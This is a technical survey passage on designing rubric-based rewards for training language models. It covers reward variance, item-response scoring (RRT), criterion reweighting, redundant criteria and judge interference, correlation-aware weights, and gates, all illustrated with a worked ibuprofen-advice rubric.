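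Even an accurate reward can train a model slowly if its variance is low. Accuracy usually means the share of answer pairs that a reward puts in the right order, so rewards of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 can be perfectly accurate with almost no variance. Razin and colleagues proved that such a reward can improve a model far more slowly than one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives a single excellent answer a much higher reward. Variance also depends on the model being trained, so a reward that works well for one model can give nearly equal scores to another model's answers.

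In the main experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with five learned reward models and a compressed version of the true reward, which kept the answers in the same order but narrowed the gaps between their scores. After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation means little, because the published rank correlations suggest that only six rewards were compared, and one of them was designed to be accurate but have low variance. Still, the policy improved much more slowly with the compressed reward than with less accurate ones. In longer training, though, inaccurate rewards stopped helping sooner and sometimes made the policy worse.

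The theory assumes exact gradients and no division by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which scales small reward differences up to full size, but *MMR1* (2025) argues that the link between variance and progress still holds under GRPO, and later work identifies noise as one reason. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out the case where seven of eight attempts tie and the other scores slightly higher. With the sample standard deviation, the leader's advantage is 2.47 and each of the others' is −0.35, however small the gap. So if a judge wrongly gives just one of eight identical answers the point for headings, training reinforces that answer as strongly as if it alone had named the danger. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that the minimum noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

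Dropping the division does not reliably help. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), it improved results when rewards were noisy and close together, but made little difference when they were free of noise. In *GDPO* (2026), models learning to call software tools without the division formatted 0% of their answers correctly, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) explains the benefit of the division as an adaptive step size. A reward that clearly separates attempts avoids this trade-off.

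### Rubric Response Theory

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* proposes a different way to turn verdicts into a reward. Its method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), applies the two-parameter model to single attempts, with an attempt's unknown quality $z$ in place of a model's ability. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the attempt's whole pattern of verdicts:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \Bigl(v_j\log P_j(z) + (1-v_j)\log\bigl(1-P_j(z)\bigr)\Bigr) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

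Here $P_j(z)=\Phi(a_j(z-b_j))$ is the chance that an attempt of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic curve. The last term adds the prior assumption that most attempts have a quality near zero, and $\sigma$ sets how widely quality varies.

A small neural network predicts the discrimination $a_j$ and difficulty $b_j$ from the text of the question and the criterion, so RRT can score answers to questions with new rubrics. At each training step, the program estimates the quality of the current attempts, then adjusts the network to make the verdicts on those attempts more probable.

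A calculation with the ibuprofen rubric shows how this breaks ties. Suppose recommending a professional (C2) is easy, with $b=-1$, and offering an alternative (C3) is hard, with $b=1$. The other two criteria have $b=0$, and $\sigma$ and every $a_j$ equal 1.

| Criteria the attempt meets | Rubric score | RRT reward |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, headings and professional | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Risk, headings and alternative | 0.8 | 0.42 |
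| Alternative only | 0.2 | −0.42 |
| Professional only | 0.2 | −0.55 |

A strong attempt loses more by missing the easy criterion (C2) than by missing the hard one (C3), while a weak attempt gains more by meeting C3 than by meeting C2. Fixed point values cannot reproduce both orderings, because C2 would have to be worth more than C3 for the first and less for the second.

A theorem generalises the example. It rates a reward $T$ by how fast its average rises with quality, compared with its noise:

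$$\frac{\left(\frac{d}{dz}\mathbb{E}[T\mid z]\right)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(T\mid z)}.$$

This ratio can't exceed the total information that the criteria provide at $z$. A sum of points reaches the maximum only if

$$w_j \propto \frac{a_j\,\varphi(u_j)}{P_j(1-P_j)}, \qquad u_j=a_j(z-b_j),$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The right-hand side changes with $z$, so if two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points is best at every level of quality.

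This conclusion depends on the choice of curve. With the logistic curve, the same condition reduces to $w_j \propto a_j$, so one fixed set of points is best everywhere and difficulty no longer affects the ranking. The two curves are usually hard to tell apart in data. The theorem is therefore a weaker argument against fixed points than it first appears, and the main support for RRT is its results.

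#### Results

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four collections of tasks, with eight attempts per question and GPT-5.5 as the judge. Policies trained with RRT met 1.7 percentage points more criteria on average than policies trained with GRPO on ordinary points. On medical and scientific criteria that the base model often missed, most of the gains were between 2.8 and 5.6 points. The RRT policies also wrote shorter answers, so padding doesn't explain the improvement. But the overall gain did not carry over to other models. RRT was 0.2 points behind GRPO on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points ahead on Llama-3.1-8B.

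To test the effect on ties, the researchers set every discrimination to 1 and looked at pairs of attempts that had met the same number of criteria. RRT separated 83.3% of these pairs in medicine and 39.3% in science, while the logistic curve would have separated none. The practical difference was smaller, because ordinary points with unequal weights already separate many such pairs. Compared with ordinary points, RRT reduced the share of tied pairs by about 2.2 percentage points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Attempts with identical verdicts remain tied under either method.

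RRT can also reduce the amount of judging. It selects the criterion that should reveal most about the current attempts, has the judge check it, updates the quality estimates and then selects another. With half of the criteria judged, RRT's average scores stayed within 0.1 points of GRPO with full judging, and its training steps in medicine and science took 24–29% less time than when all criteria were judged. GRPO's score fell by 2.3 points when it used a random half of the criteria.

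A drawback of the selection is that it tends to skip criteria that nearly every attempt meets, including safety criteria. With full judging, RRT's quality estimate would fall sharply if a policy began telling readers to stop taking lisinopril, because the policy would be failing a very easy criterion.

The researchers trained only one policy per condition. Their confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so chance could account for differences of a point or two. RRT also assumes that verdicts are independent once an attempt's quality is known, but the researchers found that verdicts on similarly worded criteria still depended on each other. When they simulated a judge that was lenient towards longer answers, counting the criteria met preserved the correct advantages slightly better than RRT did. All the policy results are rubric scores, not judgments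 of whole answers.

### Reweighting criteria by how much attempts differ

Two other methods keep the weighted sum but change its weights during training. Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, starts from the author's weights. After each pass through the training questions, it calculates the share $p_j$ of attempts that met criterion $j$ and the standard deviation of the verdicts, $g_j=\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$. It then compares $g_j$ with the weighted average $\bar g$ for criteria in the same category, such as accuracy or completeness, and sets a target factor of

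$$\hat\alpha_j = \tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g}, \quad \text{kept between } 0.67 \text{ and } 1.5.$$

Each pass moves the multiplier on the author's weight a fifth of the way towards this target. Each category keeps the same total weight, so style criteria can't gain weight that belongs to accuracy criteria.

POW3R widened the spread of rewards within a group by 25–37%. This alone doesn't show that the policy would learn more, because GRPO's division by the spread cancels any uniform widening. Any benefit must come from changing the relative influence of the criteria that vary, or from breaking exact ties. The training results are better evidence, since each is an average of three runs. On HealthBench, POW3R raised Qwen3-4B's score from 28.0 to 32.7. Fixed weights reached 29.6, and fixed weights with balanced categories reached 30.5. Across three models on HealthBench and three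 on a set of image questions, POW3R beat balanced categories alone by 0.8 to 2.2 points.

*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) introduces DIVA, which gives more weight to criteria whose scores vary more across the answers to a question. This is intended to stop trivial or redundant criteria from diluting the reward, and the paper reports an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Qwen3-8B. In the RRT experiments on Qwen3.5-4B, policies trained with DIVA earned 73.1% of the available points, compared with 73.8% for ordinary GRPO, 74.7% for POW3R and 75.5% for RRT. Each method was run only once, so the comparison can't establish a ranking, but it gives no sign that variance alone is a better weight than the rubric author's points.

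### When trivial criteria vary the most

How much attempts vary on a criterion may have little to do with how important the criterion is. Suppose one of eight attempts names the risk of taking ibuprofen and four use headings. The variance is 0.11 for the risk criterion and 0.25 for headings. If these variances were the weights, an attempt with headings and no warning would score higher than one with the warning and no headings. *MatrixReward* (2026), which also derives weights from the spread of results, acknowledges that these weights do not reflect "how important that rubric is for the query" and combines them with prior weights.

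POW3R largely avoids this reversal. If the two criteria were the only ones in their category, its target weights would be 4.8 for the risk and 1.2 for headings, close to the original 5 and 1. Because POW3R limits the factors, a criterion also can't end up weighing less than another in the same category if the author gave it at least 2.24 times the other's weight. Criteria with closer weights can still switch order. For example, headings, worth 1 point, could in principle outweigh advice to ask a professional, worth 2.

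RRT offers no such guarantee, because its reward ignores the author's points. In the worked example, naming the risk and using headings have the same difficulty and discrimination, so they count equally. If headings were unrelated to the other criteria, their estimated discrimination should be low, and RRT would give them less influence. That would not happen if good attempts also tended to use headings.

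Disagreement between verdicts can also come from the judge. If a judge decided a vague criterion by tossing a coin, its verdicts would have a variance of about 0.25, the highest possible, so weighting by variance would give the most weight to the least reliable criterion. *RAR^2* (2026) addresses this by separating stable differences between answers from noise in the judgments of a single answer. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) uses a criterion only if its reliability is at least 0.8 and attempts differ enough on it. It also doesn't redistribute the weight of unused criteria, so a trivial criterion can't receive the weight of an essential one that doesn't currently separate the attempts.

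Another option is to give more weight to criteria that the policy often fails. In the example, the risk would gain more weight than headings, because seven attempts miss it and only four lack headings. *CompoWorld* (2026) weights criteria this way and reports an evaluation score of about 0.75 near step 110, compared with 0.70 without reweighting. However, an irrelevant criterion may also have a high failure rate, and it would then gain weight too. *MetaRubric* (2026) adjusts weights for groups of criteria with the same severity, from "nice-to-have" to contraindication, and tries to preserve the rubric's priorities. Neither method provides a training signal from a criterion that all eight attempts fail.

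### Criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones

If every attempt meets every criterion, reweighting the criteria can't help and someone has to write new ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the new criteria should distinguish the best answers from merely good ones, because reward errors among high-scoring answers do the most damage.

Their argument starts from a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The ideal trained policy is

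$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of an answer scoring 1.0 against one scoring 0.5 by $e^5$, or about 148. The trained policy therefore mostly gives answers from the top of the scoring range, and errors lower down hardly affect it.

Zhang and colleagues modelled true quality as evenly spread between 0 and 1 and reversed the reward's ranking in different parts of that range. When the ranking was wrong among the best answers, the policy improved at first and then declined as it moved further from the original model. When the reward ranked only the top tenth correctly, the policy still came close to the best possible result at moderate distances from the original model.

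The model also implies a limit on this kind of damage. If the reward reverses the ranking of only the best 10% of answers, even unlimited training ends at the 90th percentile of the original model's answers. Confusing excellent answers with good ones therefore can't explain why some policies end up worse than the base model. That decline requires the reward to give top scores to poor answers, such as the long list of drug interactions.

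Zhang and colleagues turned the argument into a procedure for revising rubrics. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric, and a judge uses it to score a pool of answers from strong models. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or refines criteria to distinguish them. For example, the two best answers might both meet all four criteria in the ibuprofen rubric, while only one explains that dehydration raises the risk. Repeating the process focuses the rubric on differences among the highest-scoring answers.

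They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the resulting rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the model. The table shows the health results.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Revised with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Revised with four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
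| Revised with four pairs of great, diverse answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest test, because they have the same number of pairs and differ only in the quality of the answers. The further gains could come partly from extra rounds of revision. GPT-4.1 also chose the winners, by design, so the win rates favour policies that match its preferences. HealthBench uses physicians' criteria, so the improvement there makes it less likely that the gains only reflect GPT-4.1's preferences.

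A rubric revised once before training can still stop separating a model's attempts as training proceeds. Tyagi and colleagues cite two methods that keep revising the rubric during training. OnlineRubrics, by Rezaei and colleagues, derives criteria from comparisons between pairs of answers, and DR Tulu, by Shao and colleagues, updates its rubrics as the policy learns to do long research tasks. These revisions can capture differences that a fixed rubric no longer does, but they also change what the reward measures, so a score of 0.7 late in training may represent a better answer than 0.8 did earlier.

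RubricHub instead generates criteria in stages, from coarse to fine, to make them highly discriminative from the start. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy learned to write much longer answers when trained on this collection, so criteria designed to discriminate can still be gamed.

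## Double counting: several criteria that reward the same thing

A rubric can separate answers clearly and still rank them badly if several of its criteria reward the same thing. RIFT's experts found this fault, which they call redundancy, in about a quarter of the rubrics they read.

Qi and colleagues give two tests for double counting. The main one is whether two criteria provide different information about an answer or reward one property twice. The other is to consider what would change if one of them were deleted. If the rubric would still cover the same things and only the division of points would change, the criterion is redundant. Their example is an essay rubric with five points each for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and writing that is "easy to understand", so a confusing essay loses all 15 points for a single fault.

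Two criteria can be separate checks even if one depends on the other. Suppose a user asks for a person's name and age in JSON. One criterion requires valid JSON and another requires the keys "name" and "age". A program can't find the keys unless the JSON is valid, but some valid outputs will lack the age, so both criteria are useful. Qi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to checking whether code compiles and whether it passes its tests.

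They also call a criterion redundant if another one fully covers it, which makes the line harder to draw than these examples suggest. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric kept C1, which requires both the blood-pressure and the kidney risk, and gained a criterion for the kidney risk alone. Every answer that meets C1 would meet the new criterion, just as every output with the right keys is valid JSON. The new criterion would add weight to the kidney risk, but it would also give partial credit to answers that mention only that risk. Whether that is a fault depends on whether such answers occur and whether the rubric's author wants to score them differently.

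When one criterion is a prerequisite for others, a single error can also lose the points for all of them. One of RIFT's sample rubrics gives 3 points for valid JSON, 2 for the right keys, 2 for the right value types and 1 for leaving out any commentary. A response with a missing bracket could lose 7 of the 8 points. That penalty is reasonable if a program has to read the output, but harsh if a person will.

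### How two paraphrases reverse a ranking

On the original ibuprofen rubric, answer A names the danger and scores 0.7, while answer B sends the reader to a pharmacist without naming the danger and scores 0.5. Suppose the rubric's author adds two paraphrases of C2, "recommends speaking to a pharmacist or doctor" and "suggests checking with a health professional first", worth 2 points each.

| Rubric | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
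|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| With one paraphrase | 12 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| With two paraphrases | 14 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The order reverses although neither answer has changed. Advice to ask a professional is now worth 6 points, more than the 5 for naming the danger. More generally, if an answer scores $S$ on a rubric worth $W$ points, and someone adds $w$ points' worth of copies of an existing criterion, the score changes by

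$$+\frac{w(1-S)}{W+w}\ \text{ if the answer meets the criterion,} \qquad -\frac{wS}{W+w}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Among answers that miss the repeated criterion, those with the highest scores lose the most. A duplicated penalty affects only the answers that incur it. If the 5-point penalty for telling the reader to stop taking lisinopril were counted twice, the answer that scored 0.2 would total −3 points and score 0.

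Double counting can distort training more than it distorts a ranking. In the earlier group of four attempts, one was like A, two were like B, and the last only used headings and recommended a pharmacist. Under the original rubric, the attempt like A had an advantage of +1.4. With the two paraphrases, the scores become 0.50, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.50, and the advantages become −1, +1, +1 and −1. Training would then discourage the first attempt, the only one that names the danger, as strongly as the last.

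Repetition is a problem mainly because it changes the weights without anyone deciding to change them. An author who thought C2 deserved 6 points could have given it 6 points, and every score would be the same. Splitting a criterion can also change the weights by accident, unless the parts share the original points, as they did in Dixit and Hosseini's experiment. If someone split C1 into two criteria and left each at 5 points, the danger would count double.

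### When different criteria get the same verdicts

An editor can find paraphrases by reading the rubric. Criteria with different meanings can also have the effect of double counting if their verdicts nearly always agree, but an editor can see this only after a judge has graded some answers. Sometimes the agreement comes from the answers themselves, because one that explains the kidney risk well is also likely to suggest a safer painkiller. The grading can also produce it, through what the psychologist Edward Thorndike called the halo effect. In 1920 he found that ratings of a man's intelligence, industry and reliability were suspiciously alike, and concluded that raters were marking their general impression of him.

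#### School writing tests

*Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) investigated what looked like a halo effect in a writing test in Western Australia. Each year about 200 raters marked some 87,000 pupils' stories on nine criteria, most of them with levels from 0 to 7. The totals bunched around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for a pupil who gets all 1s, all 2s or all 3s. About 55% of pupils had the same mark on at least seven of the nine criteria.

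The researchers first suspected that the raters' overall impressions caused the pattern. They had nine people mark each story in a sample of 632, each marking one criterion without seeing the others' marks. The pattern persisted, and they concluded that overall impressions were not the main cause. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who marks only vocabulary still reads the whole story and may mark a good story generously.

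The researchers then looked for overlapping descriptions. At the same level, for example, one criterion credited two or more events in sequence and another credited two or more connected ideas. Rewriting such descriptions reduced the pattern only modestly in a trial with 300 stories. The pattern disappeared under a new rubric that gave each criterion as many levels as the researchers' colleagues could distinguish in real stories, from three for paragraphing to seven for vocabulary. Scores had bunched for five years under the old rubric and were smoothly distributed for three years under the new one. The new rubric also replaced several criteria, so the number of levels may not fully explain the change.

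A reliability check would have favoured the old rubric. Its internal reliability index was 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the new one, because marks that repeat the same judgement look consistent.

Yes-or-no criteria have no scale of levels to align, so this cause probably doesn't apply to the rubrics that model judges use. But the experiments suggest that grading criteria separately and rewording the ones that overlap may not be enough to make verdicts independent.

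#### Interference in model judges

Having a model judge check all of a rubric's criteria in one call can save money, but according to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the verdict on each criterion then depends partly on which others accompany it. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict when it judged a criterion alone as when it judged it with the others in 88.7% of cases. Because each answer has many criteria, all of the verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. Chance variation explains little of this, since the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated a grading under the same conditions. Reordering the criteria or adding criteria from unrelated conversations also changed verdicts.

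This alone is not evidence of a halo effect, which would pull verdicts together. In one example, judging three criteria at once raised one mark from 3 to 4 and lowered another from 3 to 2. Judging criteria separately isn't always more accurate. Measured against GPT-4.1's verdicts, Qwen3-32B did slightly better when it judged criteria separately (83.0% against 81.5%), but Qwen3-8B did better when it judged them together (77.3% against 72.9%).

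The researchers also trained judges to give the same verdicts in both settings. This training can evidently make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. On ResearchQA, the share of answers for which all of Qwen3-8B's verdicts matched rose from 22% to 59%. But when the same model judged HealthBench criteria together, training lowered its agreement with GPT-4.1 from 77.3% to 73.1%.

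#### Yen's Q3

Item response models assume local independence, meaning that verdicts are independent once an answer's quality is known. Psychometricians often check this with Q3, a statistic that Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. For each pair of criteria, it takes the difference between each verdict and the probability that the fitted model predicted, then correlates the differences:

$$Q_{3,jk} = \operatorname{corr}\bigl(v_j - P_j(\hat\theta),\ v_k - P_k(\hat\theta)\bigr).$$

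Here $\hat\theta$ is the estimated quality of the answer. If C2 and its paraphrase always get the same verdict, an answer that unexpectedly meets one also unexpectedly meets the other, and Q3 is high. If two criteria agree only because good answers tend to meet both, $\hat\theta$ already accounts for the agreement, and Q3 is near zero or slightly negative. Analysts often investigate pairs with Q3 above about 0.2.

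Treating overlapping criteria as independent makes a rubric look more precise than it is. Eight paraphrases of one criterion would appear to give the same precision as eight separate criteria, although they provide little more evidence than one paraphrase would.

Q3 doesn't show why two criteria agree. An evaluator can narrow down the cause by having the judge grade the two criteria both separately and together. Agreement that appears only when they are graded together must come from the judge. A halo effect that changes every criterion's score equally is harder to detect, because it would become part of the fitted model's estimate of answer quality, and Q3 could stay low.

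### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling for Open-ended Tasks* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tries to remove repetition while writing a rubric and to reduce the effect of any that remains. The paper compares the problem to medical diagnosis, where two blood tests, CRP and ESR, both rise with inflammation, so a physician should not count two high results as independent evidence.

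#### The error bound

Their argument treats each criterion as a voter on which of two answers is better. A vote for the better answer counts as +1 and a vote for the worse one as −1, and a criterion's edge $\mu_k$ is its average vote. A criterion that always votes, and is right 65% of the time, has an edge of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. Let $\Sigma$ hold the variances and covariances of the votes' errors. Then the probability that the weighted total picks the wrong answer is at most

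$$e^{-\Xi/2}, \qquad \Xi = \frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w}.$$

The numerator is the square of the combined edge, and the denominator is the variance of the combined error. A new criterion increases both, so it helps only if it increases the numerator by a larger percentage than the denominator.

If every criterion has an edge of 0.3 and an error variance of 1, two independent criteria with equal weights give $\Xi = 0.6^2/2 = 0.18$. Adding a near-duplicate of one of them, with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, raises the combined edge to 0.9 and the variance to 3 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.8, so $\Xi$ falls to 0.81/4.8, or about 0.169.

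| Criteria | Ratio $\Xi$ |
|---|---|
| Two independent criteria | 0.180 |
| Plus a near-duplicate, equal weights | 0.169 |
| Plus a near-duplicate, correlation-aware weights | 0.180 |
| Plus a third independent criterion, equal weights | 0.270 |

Shen and colleagues propose the correlation-aware weights, $w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. In this example, each of the two similar criteria gets about 73% of the independent one's weight, which cancels the harm from double counting. The best possible weight would be 53%, for a ratio of 0.185, so including a near-duplicate helps slightly if its weight is low enough.

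The bound is too loose to predict how accurate a rubric will be. At a ratio of 0.18, it guarantees only that the error rate is at most 91%, while a coin toss is wrong 50% of the time. It would take sixteen independent criteria to bring the bound below 50%. If every pair of criteria had an error correlation of just 0.1, the ratio could never exceed 0.9, and the bound could not fall below 64% however many criteria were added. The bound is more useful as a reason to look for criteria whose errors differ.

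The formula concerns correlated errors, but Shen and colleagues estimate $\Sigma$ from verdicts without knowing which answers are better. Their estimate therefore includes agreement that arises because two criteria are both right, and the method reduces the criteria's weights for that too. This agreement adds only about 0.09 to the covariance of two criteria with edges of 0.3, but it would add 0.64 if the edges were 0.8.

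#### Splitting and filtering

The method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), starts by having a model propose a rubric based on the question and eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model writes two more specific criteria to replace or supplement it. RRD then discards any new criterion that favours an answer from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. It also discards a criterion if a model finds that an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning. The process stops after a set number of rejected proposals, 15 in the main experiments. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

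The filter misses some overlapping criteria. In one published example, a user asks for the shortest possible sales email for a website-speed service. The final rubric has 30 criteria. One rewards saying that faster sites can improve search rankings, and the next rewards the same point in different words. Two others reward tailoring the offer to the recipient's line of business. The initial rubric limited the email to 100 words, but the final one has only a vague criterion about concise language, so an email written to earn most of the points would be long.

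#### Results with the rubrics as judges

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which GPT-4o preferred the right answer when using each kind of rubric. The JudgeBench test used 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. PPE has 10,200 pairs with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
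| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| RRD, weights chosen by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| RRD, correlation-aware weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Rubrics written from the question alone made the judge less accurate than it was with no rubric. Its accuracy with them was 42.9%, which is below chance, perhaps because many pairs tied and a tie doesn't pick a winner. Most of the improvement from 42.9% to 73.3% came from showing the rubric's author some sample answers, which added 23.9 points and has little to do with repetition. RRD's splitting and filtering added 3.2 points, and correlation-aware weights another 3.3.

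The correlation-aware weights scored 0.9 points higher on JudgeBench than weights that a model assigned, a difference of about three pairs out of 350. The gains on PPE are less likely to be due to chance because its sample is much larger, but evidence in the next section suggests that such weights add little.

None of these comparisons removes only the redundancy filter, so they can't show how much harm repeated criteria do. The most relevant evidence comes from raising the stopping threshold from 15 rejected proposals to 20. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with correlation-aware weights. The theory predicts this pattern if the extra criteria mostly repeated earlier ones. However, accuracy with equal weights also fluctuated across lower thresholds, so noise could explain part of the drop.

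#### Results in training

Shen and colleagues then used the rubrics as rewards. They trained two small models on 4,000 user questions, with GPT-4o writing the rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B judging. They used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. They tested the trained models on BiGGen Bench, a collection of general tasks, and on the hard subset of HealthBench.

| Rubric used as the reward | Qwen3-4B, BiGGen | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B, BiGGen | Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench |
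|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.9 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| Written once, with sample answers | 79.2 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 47.2 |
| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 60.1 | 68.6 | 47.6 |
| RRD, correlation-aware weights | 82.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

RRD scored highest in all four columns, and correlation-aware weights beat equal weights by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Each condition has only one score, so differences this small could come from variation between training runs, though their consistent direction is some evidence of a real effect. The HealthBench scores are not comparable with those from other studies because the grading was evidently more lenient. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 55.9%, well above the 46% that Ravichandran and colleagues reported for GPT-5 on the same part of the benchmark.

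Shen and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B's reward during training rose by 150–160% with RRD and by only 10–20% with earlier rubric methods. This comparison is much less informative, because each policy was scored with a different rubric. The percentage increase can be larger on a rubric where the untrained model scores poorly.

### The case for keeping repeated criteria

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang et al., 2026) argues that repeated criteria can be useful. In its method, a model writes criteria in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. Each role gives its criteria weights from 1 to 3. The method pools the lists and deletes a criterion only if its wording exactly matches an earlier one. Fu and colleagues reason that if several roles ask for nearly the same thing, it is probably important, and that merging their criteria would remove the extra weight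 it deserves. They also distrust merging because another model would have to decide which criteria overlap.

Their experiments give this some support. When a model merged similar criteria and removed conflicting ones, accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points for every judge tested, on both benchmarks used for this test. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, it fell from 65.1% to 57.1% on JudgeBench. But the drop can't be attributed to the loss of repetition, because the same step removed conflicting criteria and may have deleted useful ones by mistake. A cleaner test would merge only the near-duplicates and give each merged criterion the combined weight of the criteria it replaces.

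Another of their experiments suggests that variety mattered more than repetition. They ran an ordinary rubric writer five times and pooled the results in the same way. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, accuracy on JudgeBench was 45.1%, compared with 40.9% for a single run and 55.1% for the five roles. Repeated runs of one prompt should produce many near-duplicate criteria, yet pooling them improved accuracy much less than using five different roles did.

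Repetition is good evidence of importance when rubric writers work independently and include a criterion because it matters. If five physicians who had never seen each other's rubrics all required a warning about the kidneys, it would be sensible to give that warning extra weight. But Fu and colleagues' five roles are prompts to a single model, and all are given the same sample answer. If that model tends to recommend seeing a professional, the criteria from all five roles may include that recommendation.

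Even independent authors may repeat whatever comes to mind most easily, so counting repetitions can reward the criterion that was easiest to think of. Suppose all five roles give one point for advice to ask a pharmacist, and only the subject expert thinks of the danger to the kidneys and gives it three points. The pooled rubric would then give five points for the pharmacist advice and three for the danger.

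Where agreement between authors does reflect importance, a single criterion with a higher weight can record it just as well. Keeping the paraphrases can also average out the judge's mistakes. If the judge gets 10% of verdicts wrong at random, the variance is 3.24 for one 6-point criterion and 1.08 for three 2-point paraphrases. This reduction requires the judge's mistakes on the paraphrases to be independent. If it misreads the answer and gets all three wrong together, the variance is 3.24 again.

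## Weights and trade-offs: when minor points outweigh the main one

Repeated criteria give a minor property extra weight by accident. A rubric without repetition can also overweight minor properties if its author gives too few points to the most important requirement. A weighted sum lets credit on one criterion make up for failure on another, so answer B ties with an answer that only names the danger.

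If C1 were worth 6 points instead of 5, it would outweigh the other three criteria together, and every answer that names the danger would beat every answer that doesn't. But only one criterion in a rubric can be worth more than half the points. An author with two essential requirements can't protect both through weights alone and needs a different scoring rule.

### Gates, penalties and minimum scores

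A gate is a criterion that an answer must meet before its other points count. With a minimum score, an answer gets no credit if its total is too low. The table compares a gate, a minimum score, a penalty and the ordinary weighted sum on the ibuprofen rubric.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Gate on C1 | 3-point penalty for missing C1 | Minimum score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
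| Names only the risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Only the gate rules out compensation completely. The penalty acts like a heavier weight, since missing C1 now lowers the score by 8 points instead of 5, but B's other points still count. The minimum score can't separate B from the answer that names only the risk, because both total 0.5. The rule in *ClinConsensus* has a similar limit, since it depends on how many criteria an answer meets, not which ones.

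A gate makes the score depend heavily on one verdict. If the judge wrongly fails a perfect answer on C1, the weighted sum falls from 1.0 to 0.5, but the gated score falls to 0. C1 also combines two risks, so an answer that explains the kidney danger well but omits blood pressure would score 0.

In training, a gate removes the signal when every attempt fails it. In the earlier group with two attempts like B and two that score 0.3, all four would score 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the question. That is probably better than reinforcing the attempts like B, as the weighted sum does, but the policy then has to produce the warning by chance. A gate on C1 also doesn't penalize padding, because the long list of interactions includes the danger and still scores 1.0.

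### Failure score retention

Aich and colleagues measure compensation with a statistic they call failure score retention, the share of points an answer keeps if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. For C1 in the ibuprofen rubric, it is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. For a whole rubric, they take the highest value among the core criteria $C$:

$$\text{FSR} = \max_{i \in C}\left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}\right).$$

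This identifies the core criterion whose failure loses the fewest points. If offering an alternative (C3) also counted as core, the rubric's retention would rise to 0.8, because a response that fails C3 loses only 2 points.

One example is a rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project for external review. It gives 5 points for the filename, 5 for reporting an error figure, 5 for clear headings and 1 for the right recommendation. A memo that makes the wrong recommendation can still score 15 of the 16 points, or 94%. In a better version, the recommendation is worth 5 points, the figure 3 and the filename 1, so a memo with the same mistake can score at most 4 of 9 points, or 44%.

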